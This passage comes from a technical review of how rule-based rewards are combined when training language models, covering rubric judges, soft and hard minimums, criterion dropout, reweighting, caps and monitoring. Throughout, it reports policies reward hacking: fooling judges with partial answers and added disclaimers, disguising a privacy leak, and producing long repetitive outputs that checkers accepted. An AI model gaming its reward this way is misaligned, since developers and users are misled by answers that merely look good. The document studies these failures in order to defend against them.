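A fixed list of rules partly closes this escape, because the policy cannot shorten the list. But an almost empty response still breaks few prohibitions, such as those against revealing an address or insulting someone. It can score low only on a rule that requires useful content. A judge that counts inapplicable rules as satisfied, as the one in *AutoRule* does, would make the escape easier.

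Adding verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3. The reward was still unsafe in some settings. When the researchers doubled the process rewards for another model, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct.

### How judges are fooled by rubric answers

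The final exploit in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was obvious to any reader, but rubric judges often make subtler mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study from May 2026, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

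At regular checkpoints, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had started to accept. They counted an acceptance as wrong if all three of their reference models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong acceptances rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

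Before training, 10.3% of this judge's verdicts were wrong acceptances, the same rate used earlier for a weak medical judge. The false-positive rate was higher, because the 10.3% is a share of all verdicts, including those on criteria that the response met. Even so, it was hard to tell from ordinary responses how many of the policy's later gains would be false.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances by the reason for the mistake.

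| Type of mistake | Share | What the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met requirement | 36.0% | One of two required points, or fewer items than the criterion asked for |
| Unstated content | 34.6% | A claim that the judge inferred, or a claim without its required explanation |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | A related idea, or text on the right topic that lacked the specific claim |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Using several judges helps less when they share error patterns like this.

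The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was marking a criterion with two required parts as met when the response satisfied only one. This is a particular concern for ProRubric, whose judge gives one verdict on a whole group of criteria. Taking the minimum of separate verdicts avoids such compound questions but leads to more wrong rejections.

Better judging did not fully solve the problem. With the strong medical judge, the three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

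Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Among them, criteria for safety disclaimers improved the most, with the share met rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share met for specific factual claims, which are harder to get right, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. If the reward were the minimum of the rule scores, adding disclaimers would stop increasing it once their score was no longer the lowest.

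## What changing the temperature does in experiments

The sharpness k controls how much the lowest rule score dominates the reward, and so how much a policy gains by fooling the model that gave that score. Few experiments have varied k. Gao and colleagues fixed k at 1, and Cheng and colleagues fixed their temperature at 0.1 (k = 10). Most of the evidence comes from Montero and colleagues at Apple, whose October 2026 version of the RVPO paper compares the average, the soft minimum and the hard minimum at three model sizes.

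### Medical rubrics

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and gpt-4o-mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on each. Training lasted 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt.

The soft minimum combined the standardized scores, and its k rose steadily from 0.5 to 2.0 during training. If half the group fails a criterion, a failure has 2.7 times the weight of a pass at k = 0.5 and 55 times at k = 2.0. The combined score was therefore close to an average at the start of training and much closer to a minimum by the end.

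Every 50 steps, the researchers tested the policy on all 5,000 HealthBench questions. The table shows the best of the six test scores and the last one, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

| Reward | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted average of raw scores | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
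| Average of standardized scores | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |

The soft minimum beat the average of standardized scores at every model size, and the gap was much wider at the end of training than at the peak. With 14 billion parameters, the mean score for runs that used averaging fell from 0.207 at the peak to 0.042 at the end, with a final standard deviation of 0.084 between runs. Four runs ending at zero and one at 0.21 would produce exactly that final mean and standard deviation, so much of the gap in final scores probably reflects how many runs collapsed.

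The soft minimum's advantage over the hard minimum is less certain. The two tied for the best score at 3 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the soft minimum led by 0.011 at the peak and 0.060 at the end, but each gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The difference at 7 billion is clearer, at about three standard errors, but Montero and colleagues had chosen k using the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the same benchmark. They then used the same schedule for the other two sizes, so the results at 3 and 14 billion are fairer tests.

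Some simpler rewards also did well. At 7 billion parameters, the variance penalty and the judge's single overall score both ended at 0.160, slightly above the soft minimum. But the variance penalty was unreliable and ended at 0.023 with the smallest model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that one overall score could match stricter ways of combining criteria.

HealthBench also gives separate scores for five aspects of a response. At 7 billion parameters, policies trained on the average scored 43.1% for communication quality but only 12.3% for completeness. In single runs at that size, the soft minimum improved accuracy, completeness and context awareness, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following. A stricter formula should produce this trade-off, although Montero and colleagues caution that they did not link uneven scores in training to uneven test results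 for individual responses.

The experiments also did not establish why scores fell late in training. One possibility is that the policies learned to exploit the judge, gpt-4o-mini, which was also the weak judge in Scale AI's medical experiments. If exploitation caused the decline here too, the soft minimum reduced the exploitation but did not prevent it, since scores under the soft minimum also fell after peaking.

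### Science questions and tool calls

For science, the researchers trained one model per method at each size and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained with the soft minimum had a best and final accuracy of 38.4%. The model trained with the average of standardized scores peaked at 39.4% and ended at 37.4%, while the one trained with the hard minimum peaked at 36.9% and ended at 29.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the test shows no clear gain from the soft minimum. Montero and colleagues present the test only as a check that accuracy stayed broadly comparable.

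The tool-calling experiment followed Liu and colleagues' training recipe, with one reward for a correct tool call and another for the format. The soft minimum used a constant k of 1. The model learned the format faster and more consistently with the soft minimum than with the average of standardized scores, under which format compliance levelled off before it was complete.

This did not improve tool use. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on three categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points.

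| Reward | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Average of standardized scores | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 71.9% | 80.4% |

With two rules, standardizing the scores may already solve most of the problem. The soft minimum then mainly changes how soon the policy learns the harder rule.

### Trying different values of k

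Montero and colleagues chose the medical schedule after trying 11 settings of k on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run for each.

| Setting | Final score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Average (k = 0) | 0.026 | 0.198 |
| Constant k of 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.207 |
| Constant k of 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.171 |
| Constant k of 1 | 0.015 | 0.194 |
| Constant k of 2 | 0.083 | 0.225 |
| Constant k of 5 | 0.095 | 0.241 |
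| Constant k of 10 | 0.010 | 0.202 |
| Hard minimum | 0.000 | 0.191 |
| k rising from 0.1 to 2 | 0.132 | 0.214 |
| k rising from 0.25 to 1 | 0.082 | 0.209 |
| k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.204 | 0.230 |
| k rising from 0.5 to 5 | 0.139 | 0.198 |
| k rising from 1 to 2 | 0.000 | 0.143 |

Neither the peak score nor the final score rises or falls steadily with k. A constant k of 5 reached the highest peak, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. A schedule that raised k from 0.5 to 2 had a slightly lower peak but by far the best final score, so the researchers chose it.

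Chance could explain much of the variation in final scores. When Montero and colleagues repeated the chosen schedule with five seeds, its final score averaged 0.152 (standard deviation 0.040), compared with 0.204 in the original single run. Picking the best of many single runs tends to pick a lucky one. The final scores of the six constant settings have a standard deviation of 0.048, only slightly more than the chosen schedule's 0.040 between seeds. Their peak scores have a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.010 between seeds for the chosen schedule, so k may well affect how high a policy's score gets before it declines.

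The case for raising k during training is similarly weak. Raising it is meant to let every criterion contribute at first and then shift weight to the ones that lag behind. The five rising schedules ended at 0.111 on average, compared with 0.071 for the constant settings, but starting at 1 instead of 0.5 produced a final score of zero. The results support a moderate k over either extreme, but they don't identify a best value.

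Even at k = 5, the soft minimum differs from a hard minimum in a way that could matter. Suppose there are ten criteria and half the group fails each one, so that a pass scores +1 and a failure −1. The hard minimum is −1 whether a response fails one criterion or four. The soft minimum is −0.54 for one failure and −0.82 for four, so the policy still gets some credit for fixing three of the four failures.

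Other comparisons of smooth and hard formulas provide little evidence about temperature. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways to combine objectives, including a smooth worst-case method that gives more weight to objectives with low average scores. They found it more stable and effective than the hard version, but did not compare temperatures. The smooth method's benefits depended on the model. With rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity in mathematics, it improved all three for Qwen3-1.7B, whereas equal weights improved some at the expense of others. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under both methods.

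*ParetoSlider* (2026) describes a less favourable case in training image generators. The researchers suspected that concentrating on the worst objective interfered with the rest of their method, and they tried only one temperature.

### A rule of thumb for k

Montero and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate a reasonable scale for k from a short trial run. It starts from the small-k approximation, in which the soft minimum is the average minus a penalty of (k/2)·v, where v is the variance of a response's standardized scores across the criteria. They ask which k would make the typical penalty as large as the typical size of the lowest score:

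(k/2)·E[v] = E[|min_j z_j|]

Here z_j is the standardized score on criterion j, and E is the average over responses. Solving for k gives

k* = 2·E[|min_j z_j|] / E[v]

In the rubric experiments, k* reached about 4.4 within the first few steps and stayed there. For policies trained on the average, a response's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across criteria, so v was roughly 0.36. At that v, a k* of 4.4 corresponds to a lowest score of about −0.8.

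The formula for k* is at best a rough guide. The approximation requires k times a typical deviation to be small, but at k* = 4.4, with a typical deviation of 0.6, the product is 2.6. So k* marks roughly where the approximation stops being useful, and the derivation does not show that training works best there. The chosen medical schedule stops at 2.0, less than half of k*. The constant setting closest to k*, k = 5, had the highest peak score but a poor final score.

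The formula also ignores how reliable the rule models are. A noisy rule model can make the scores more uneven and the lowest score lower, and the formula treats this the same as a real weakness in the policy. Montero and colleagues say the formula still needs testing with other group sizes, numbers of criteria and levels of conflict between criteria.

### How random errors affect the lowest score

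Suppose a response is equally good on M rules, and each rule score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The lowest score is usually one that an error has pushed down. On average, it is below the true score by 0.56s when M is 2, 1.16s when M is 5 and 1.54s when M is 10.

This lowers the rewards of balanced responses more than those of responses with one clear weakness. Suppose there are ten rules and s is 0.1. One response truly scores 0.7 on every rule, and another truly scores 0.6 on one rule and 1.0 on the other nine. Without errors, the hard minimum gives the first response the higher reward, 0.7 to 0.6. With errors, the first response's expected minimum falls to about 0.55, while the second's stays at about 0.60 because its other scores are too high to become the lowest. The response with the lower true minimum therefore gets the higher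 reward on average.

A single unreliable rule model can also have too much influence on the reward. Suppose a response is equally good on five rules, and only the tone model makes errors, with standard deviation s. Tone is then the lowest score half the time, instead of a fifth of the time. The resulting noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.58s under the hard minimum and 0.20s under the average.

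The number of rules also matters when training compares rewards across prompts. RVPO standardizes the combined rewards over each batch, in which some prompts have five criteria and others have 17. If the standardized scores were independent and normal, the expected hard minimum would be −1.16 with five criteria and −1.79 with 17. Responses to prompts with more criteria would therefore get lower rewards on average, even if they were just as good. With a soft minimum at k = 0.5, the expected values would differ by only about 0.04.

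### Corrupting one criterion on purpose

Montero and colleagues measured how much weight an unreliable rule model receives by adding errors to one criterion's verdicts while training the 3-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. They chose a fixed position in the rubrics where the policy consistently did worst in uncorrupted runs. In two conditions, they flipped each verdict with a probability of 25% or 50%. At 50%, the verdict carries no information. In a third condition, they imitated a harsh judge by turning 25% of passes into failures.

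The table shows the criterion's weight as a multiple of an equal share, averaged over five runs. If the rule scores were combined by averaging, this weight would always be 1.

| Condition | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 25% of verdicts flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Harsh judge | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Criterion's score multiplied by 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

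Replacing the verdict with a coin toss more than doubled the criterion's weight under the hard minimum, but raised it by less than a fifth under the soft minimum. The increase was smaller because the soft minimum puts less weight on whichever score is lowest, not because it detects unreliable verdicts.

In the runs without added errors, the worst criterion got no more than about an equal share of the weight. This follows from standardizing, because a failure shared by nearly every response scores only slightly below zero and is seldom the lowest score. Random flips probably increased the weight because they made the verdicts differ within every group, and standardizing treats that variation like any other. The harsh judge had a smaller effect, perhaps because a criterion the policy usually fails has few passes for the judge to overturn.

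The errors had no detectable effect on HealthBench. Scores differed from those of runs without added errors by between −0.007 and +0.008. During training, the changes in the corrupted scores and in the judge's original verdicts also matched to within about 0.015. However, final scores at this size had standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.036 between seeds, so five runs could miss a small loss. The corruption also affected only one criterion out of at least five. Montero and colleagues claim only that they detected no harm.

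Random errors make the advantages noisier but favour no particular behaviour, so a policy cannot learn to cause them. Montero and colleagues say they tested unreliable judges, not exploitable ones, whose mistakes depend on some feature of the response. The extra weight under the hard minimum is a reason to worry about exploitable judges, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

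#### Giving a criterion less weight

For the last row of the corruption table, the researchers added no errors and instead multiplied the criterion's standardized score by 0.2, as a developer might for a low-priority rule. This moves the score towards zero, so it is seldom the lowest, and its weight under the hard minimum fell to 0.30 of an equal share. Under the soft minimum its weight was still 0.83 of an equal share, because every score keeps some weight and a score near zero is close to the middle of the range. Scaling down a rule's score therefore reduces its weight much less at a high temperature.

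In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, Montero and colleagues weighted every criterion by priority, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights. They applied the weights after standardizing, which would otherwise have cancelled them. The weights raised the average's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the unweighted soft minimum's 0.204, but lowered the soft minimum's final score to 0.078. A developer with sensible priorities might therefore do as well with a weighted average as with the soft minimum, but the researchers did not repeat this comparison with more seeds.

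### More caution for less reliable scores

A natural alternative to using one temperature for all rules is to be more cautious about less reliable scores. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, tested a version of this idea on artificial drug-design problems. A GFlowNet learns to generate candidates with probability proportional to their reward. The experiments involved no language model. The scores came from mathematical formulas, so the researchers could list every candidate and calculate the ideal result exactly.

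Each candidate gets a score for each shape a protein can take. The reward uses only the worst part of the scores, and a setting called the tail level determines how large that part is. A tail level of 1 gives the weighted average, and lower levels move the reward towards the minimum. A second setting, the radius, limits how far an adversary may change the weights to lower the reward. This adversary is similar to the one behind the soft minimum.

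Stricter settings helped most in one type of problem, where they raised the share of generated candidates that would ideally meet every requirement from 5.8% under the weighted average to 60.1%, but reduced the effective number of different successful candidates by about a third. When strict requirements and rare successes left 92% of candidates with the same minimal reward, 5 of the 12 models that learned only from their own samples got stuck. A similar problem occurs in language model training when an all-or-nothing reward gives every response in a group the same score.

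Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner then compared giving the larger radius to the less reliable of two sets of scores with giving it to the more reliable one. Giving it to the less reliable set improved results near the bottom of a stress test by 0.012 (p = 0.030, or 0.060 after correcting for two tests). The improvement did not grow with the difference in reliability, although it should have if reliability were the cause. They call the result suggestive and do not claim that it is statistically significant.

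In an earlier version of their paper, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner advised using the radius to deal with errors in the scores, but they now withdraw that advice. In all 48 combinations of problem and error that they tested, the best radius was zero. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the scores that should be high worked better. As errors in the scores grew, the best tail level rose from 0.6 to 1.0 in one type of problem and from 0.3 to 0.5 in another. A reward closer to the average therefore worked better when the scores were noisier, which for a soft minimum would mean a higher temperature. However, they judged these settings by a weighted average of the true scores, which may itself favour less strict rewards.

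## Protecting weak rule models under a minimum

Developers can audit a judge's flaws before training, mix in verified answers, add failure clauses to a rubric or train an ensemble for each rule. They can also vary which rules count, give doubtful rules less weight, make rule models harder to fool or cap their scores. The last four remedies have mostly been tested with a weighted sum or a single reward model, so their effects under a minimum have to be calculated.

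### Removing random rules from the reward

When a rubric is fixed, a policy can learn tricks that reliably satisfy its criteria. If opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized", for example, the policy is rewarded for doing so on every prompt that includes that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. The method needed no extra judge calls because the judge already graded the whole rubric in one call.

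They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on a weighted sum of scores on medical or science criteria, using gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses to prompts from a different dataset, using that dataset's criteria. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

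Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400–600.

| Model and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
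| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. The 3-point gain is doubtful, because a second run of the same setting scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The ResearchQA results are more reliable, with gains in all six comparisons, although each is a single run. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed.

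Under a weighted sum, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies a response's expected lead over its group by 1 − f, a factor that standardizing removes. What remains is noise with variance

f·(1 − f) · Σ_j w_j²·δ_j²

where δ_j is the response's verdict on criterion j minus the group's average. The noise is greatest for responses whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, as it often does for a trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

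Under a hard minimum, dropout would also change the expected reward. The lowest score would set the reward with probability 1 − f, the second-lowest with probability f·(1 − f), the third-lowest with probability f²·(1 − f), and so on. With a long list and f at one half, the first three weights are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Dropout therefore turns a hard minimum into a kind of soft minimum whose weights depend on the order of the scores but not on the gaps between them.

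Rule dropout brings back some compensation between rules. Suppose training drops one of the three rules in the running example at each step. When it drops the privacy rule, response C, which leaks an address, has the highest reward in the group and an advantage of +1.34. Averaged over the three possible omissions, its advantage is −0.48, compared with −1.21 without dropout. Disguising the leak gains 0.50 on average instead of 0.75, but the gain from removing the address shrinks in the same proportion. A developer would probably want to exempt rules like privacy from dropout, which Yang and colleagues suggest but did not test.

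Dropout could help more with conjunctive rewards. If a policy meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, 83% of groups of 16 would contain no complete success, as calculated earlier. Removing half the criteria would lower that share to 16%.

### Reweighting towards informative rules

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces another approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts currently vary within a group of the policy's responses. They report that POW3R beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

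In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, POW3R scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for no intervention. POW3R also had a higher share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected, at 42.2% compared with 40.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a criterion's verdicts vary most while the policy is learning to game it, so POW3R adds pressure at the wrong time.

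Other evidence favours POW3R. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it beat a plain weighted sum in all ten comparisons, each averaged over three runs, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. They used the same judge for training and testing, which could hide exploitation of that judge. But that can't fully explain the disagreement, because in Yang and colleagues' experiment even the training judge scored POW3R about a point lower. Yang and colleagues had only one POW3R run, and their version left out the original's smoothing over time and its balancing of criteria by category.

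A soft minimum also concentrates pressure, but it responds to low scores, while POW3R responds to verdicts that vary across responses. Suppose a trick that fools the privacy model spreads through a group of responses. POW3R gives privacy the most weight when half the responses pass. A soft minimum gives it the most weight in each response that still fails, so adding the trick to a failing response raises the reward most. Both methods therefore put extra pressure on privacy while the trick is spreading and reduce it once every response passes.

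A soft minimum can concentrate weight on one rule much more than POW3R does. POW3R limits its adjustments to between 0.67 and 1.5, so it can favour one criterion over another by a factor of at most 2.2. In response C, a soft minimum with k = 5 gives privacy 43 times the weight of either other rule. If concentration alone caused POW3R's poor result, a soft minimum should do much worse. Yet in Montero and colleagues' experiments, scores late in training usually fell less with a soft minimum than with the average. They did not establish why scores fell, so POW3R's result is still a reason to check a soft minimum for wrong acceptances.

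*MetaRubric* (2026) gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy keeps failing, as measured by a grading pass separate from the training reward. If the separate pass detects a trick that the training judge accepts, the criterion's weight rises, and so does the reward for the trick. It is therefore safer to use a separate grader to flag such tricks than to set weights.

### Giving doubtful rules less weight

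Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, try to identify unreliable rules from their scores alone. They calculate the entropy of each rule's scores,

H_j = −Σ_z p_j(z) · ln p_j(z)

where p_j(z) is the share of responses that receive score z on rule j. Entropy is zero when every response gets the same score and highest when the scores are spread evenly over all possible values. Rule j's weight in the sum is then

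w_j = exp(−H_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(−H_l/τ)

with τ = 2 by default. The weights are the same for every response, unlike those of a soft minimum.

The case for this formula is mainly empirical. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules with higher entropy less often gave the higher score to the response humans preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. The 2025 version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, found a correlation of −0.89 with 20 rules and a smaller model. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that evenly spread scores resemble random guessing.

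However, evenly spread scores can also be accurate. If responses ranged from discreet to very indiscreet, a perfect privacy model's scores would have high entropy. The paper's theorem is that a high-entropy rule would learn a weight near zero, but it assumes that such a rule does not score better responses higher, which is the point in dispute.

Entropy weights scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of responses, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li, Chen and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown how well the method resists exploitation.

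Unlike *ENCORE*, a minimum tends to give more influence to rule models with widely spread scores, because those scores reach low values more often. Suppose nine rule models give scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and a tone model gives scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, all independently. All ten models average 0.7. Under a hard minimum, the tone score sets the reward in 37% of responses and each other score in 7%. The tone scores cover three times the range, so their entropy is higher by ln 3, and *ENCORE* would give tone only 6% of the total weight.

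Multiplying the tone score by a smaller weight would make the conflict worse, because the lower score would be the minimum more often. A soft minimum can instead use entropy weights as its starting weights. This has the same effect as raising the tone score relative to the others by 0.11 at k = 5, but only by 0.03 at k = 20.

Very low entropy is also a problem. If a policy has learned to get undeserved high scores from a privacy model every time, those scores are nearly constant, so recalculating the entropies during training would give that model more weight. The 2025 version describes constant scores as unlikely and suggests they may reflect justified confidence.

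#### Judging the same response several times

Repeated judging can separate noisy scores from scores that vary because the responses do. Yin and colleagues judged each response five times on every rule. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, then the share of the variation in average verdicts that reflects stable differences between responses is

ρ = K·φ / (1 + (K − 1)·φ)

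where K is the number of verdicts. Their method drops a rule from a prompt's reward if the estimated probability that ρ is at least one half falls below 55%. It always keeps the rules with the highest weights.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%. Removing the same share of rules, chosen at random and fixed before training, lowered it to 43.1%. In blind comparisons of 100 pairs of HealthBench answers, experts preferred the new method's answer 72 times and the plain weighted sum's 9 times.

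The filter could matter more under a hard minimum, where random verdicts more than doubled one criterion's influence in Montero and colleagues' experiment. But dropping a rule would remove all protection for it. The filter also measures consistency, so it would not catch a rule model that the same sentence fools every time.

### Making a rule model harder to fool

A more direct remedy is to improve the rule model itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trained models to answer questions about images. For every criterion with a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extractor never receives the correct value, so it cannot copy that value. For criteria that need judgement, a language model gives no, half or full credit. Neither language model receives the image, because a model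 that can work out the answer may credit a response that never states it.

The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately defective responses, 250 of each type. The table shows the percentage that each version wrongly accepted.

| Version | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| With the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
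| Without limits on evidence | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Without the checking program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in every version, so testing on those alone would not have revealed these differences. Even with all precautions in place, adversarial responses passed 21.4% of the criteria the program checked and 13.7% of those the language model judged. The program's comparison is exact, but an attacker can still fool the extractor.

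The policies in that study trained on a weighted sum, with a veto for failing essential criteria. The veto is closer to a minimum than the other remedies tested, but the study did not measure how the precautions affected the final policies.

Under a minimum, a modest reduction in wrong acceptances can change which behaviour scores higher. In the earlier case where removing the address lowers response C's accuracy to 0.6, the honest answer scores 0.6. A disguise that succeeds with probability p scores 0.2 + 0.75·p on average, which exceeds 0.6 only if p is above about 53%. Lowering the disguise's success rate from 60% to 50% would therefore make the honest answer score higher.

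#### Training on attacks

Developers can also train rule models on responses designed to fool them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find such responses and adds them to the reward model's training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained with them performed better. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), Llama policies trained with adversarially trained reward models tended to drift less from the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Raising the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change those preferences.

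These experiments used reward models for overall quality. For a minimum over rules, the most useful attacks break one rule while scoring well on all the others, because a minimum rewards those tricks. Developers would probably have to repeat the process, since blocking one type of trick delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. They should also recheck the scale after retraining, in case the rule model has become stricter.

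### Capping scores

A cap treats every score above some level c_j as equal to c_j, for example because the rule model is unreliable there. Under an average, it limits how much a very high score on one rule can contribute. Under a minimum it does less, because

min_j min(r_j, c_j) = min( min_j r_j, min_j c_j )

The caps have no effect until every score is above the lowest cap, which then limits the whole reward. If a developer caps the privacy score at 0.7, no response can receive a reward above 0.7, and raising accuracy or tone beyond that level doesn't increase the reward. Capping the score of one distrusted rule model therefore weakens the training signal for every rule.

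The cap also leaves most of the reward for deception in place. With privacy capped at 0.7, disguising the leak in C gains 0.5, compared with 0.75 without the cap. C's advantage falls from +1.34 to +0.76, the same as that of B, which is decent on every rule. Training then reinforces the disguised leak as much as B, rather than more. If the disguise raises the privacy score only to 0.7, the cap has no effect.

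Lowering the cap to 0.6 would make the disguise tie with the honest answer that scores 0.6 for accuracy, but so would B and D. For yes-or-no scores, a cap only changes the value of a passing score, and standardizing the rewards within the group removes that change. Caps are therefore useful for discouraging the pursuit of extreme scores, but a minimum already does this for every rule except the lowest-scoring one.

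### What to monitor

Under a minimum, developers should record how often each rule scores lowest, splitting ties equally. Under a soft minimum, they can record each rule's average weight instead. If one rule scores lowest on almost every response, its rule model may be too strict or on the wrong scale, and the language model is getting little training on the other rules.

A sudden fall in how often a rule scores lowest is worth investigating. Suppose privacy is the lowest score in 60% of responses at step 100 but in 5% at step 140, after its scores rise sharply. The policy may have stopped disclosing private details, or it may have learned a phrase that the privacy model scores too highly. Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that, in general, the training record alone is not enough to tell which happened.

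A stronger judge can regrade samples from both steps on the privacy rule alone, to track the share of responses that the privacy model accepts and the stronger judge rejects. With 200 responses per sample and a share near 40%, the difference in this share between two samples has a standard error of about 5 points, so a rise of 15 points would be clear. If the stronger judge costs 20 times the usual price per verdict, regrading 200 responses on one rule costs as much as 4,000 ordinary verdicts. Montero and colleagues' medical experiment used at least 7,680 verdicts in every training step.

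The rule model's own pass rate is a poor substitute for a stronger judge's verdicts. At step 600 of Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria for the 8B policy trained without dropout, while the stronger judge accepted 48.7%. For the 8B policy trained with half the criteria removed, the rates were 87.1% and 52.3%. Going by the stronger judge's verdicts, the training judge wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of all criteria, so almost all its errors were wrong acceptances.

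Yang and colleagues check whether the two judges' scores move apart during training, which a constant bias cannot cause. They do not interpret the size of the gap at any one time, because either judge may be consistently strict or lenient. Random variation can still move the scores slightly. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade 100 fixed answers four times, the total score changed between runs for 24 answers. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, it changed for 60. A stronger judge may miss the same trick as the rule model, so developers need some human labels for any rule whose scores rise suddenly, even if the two judges agree.
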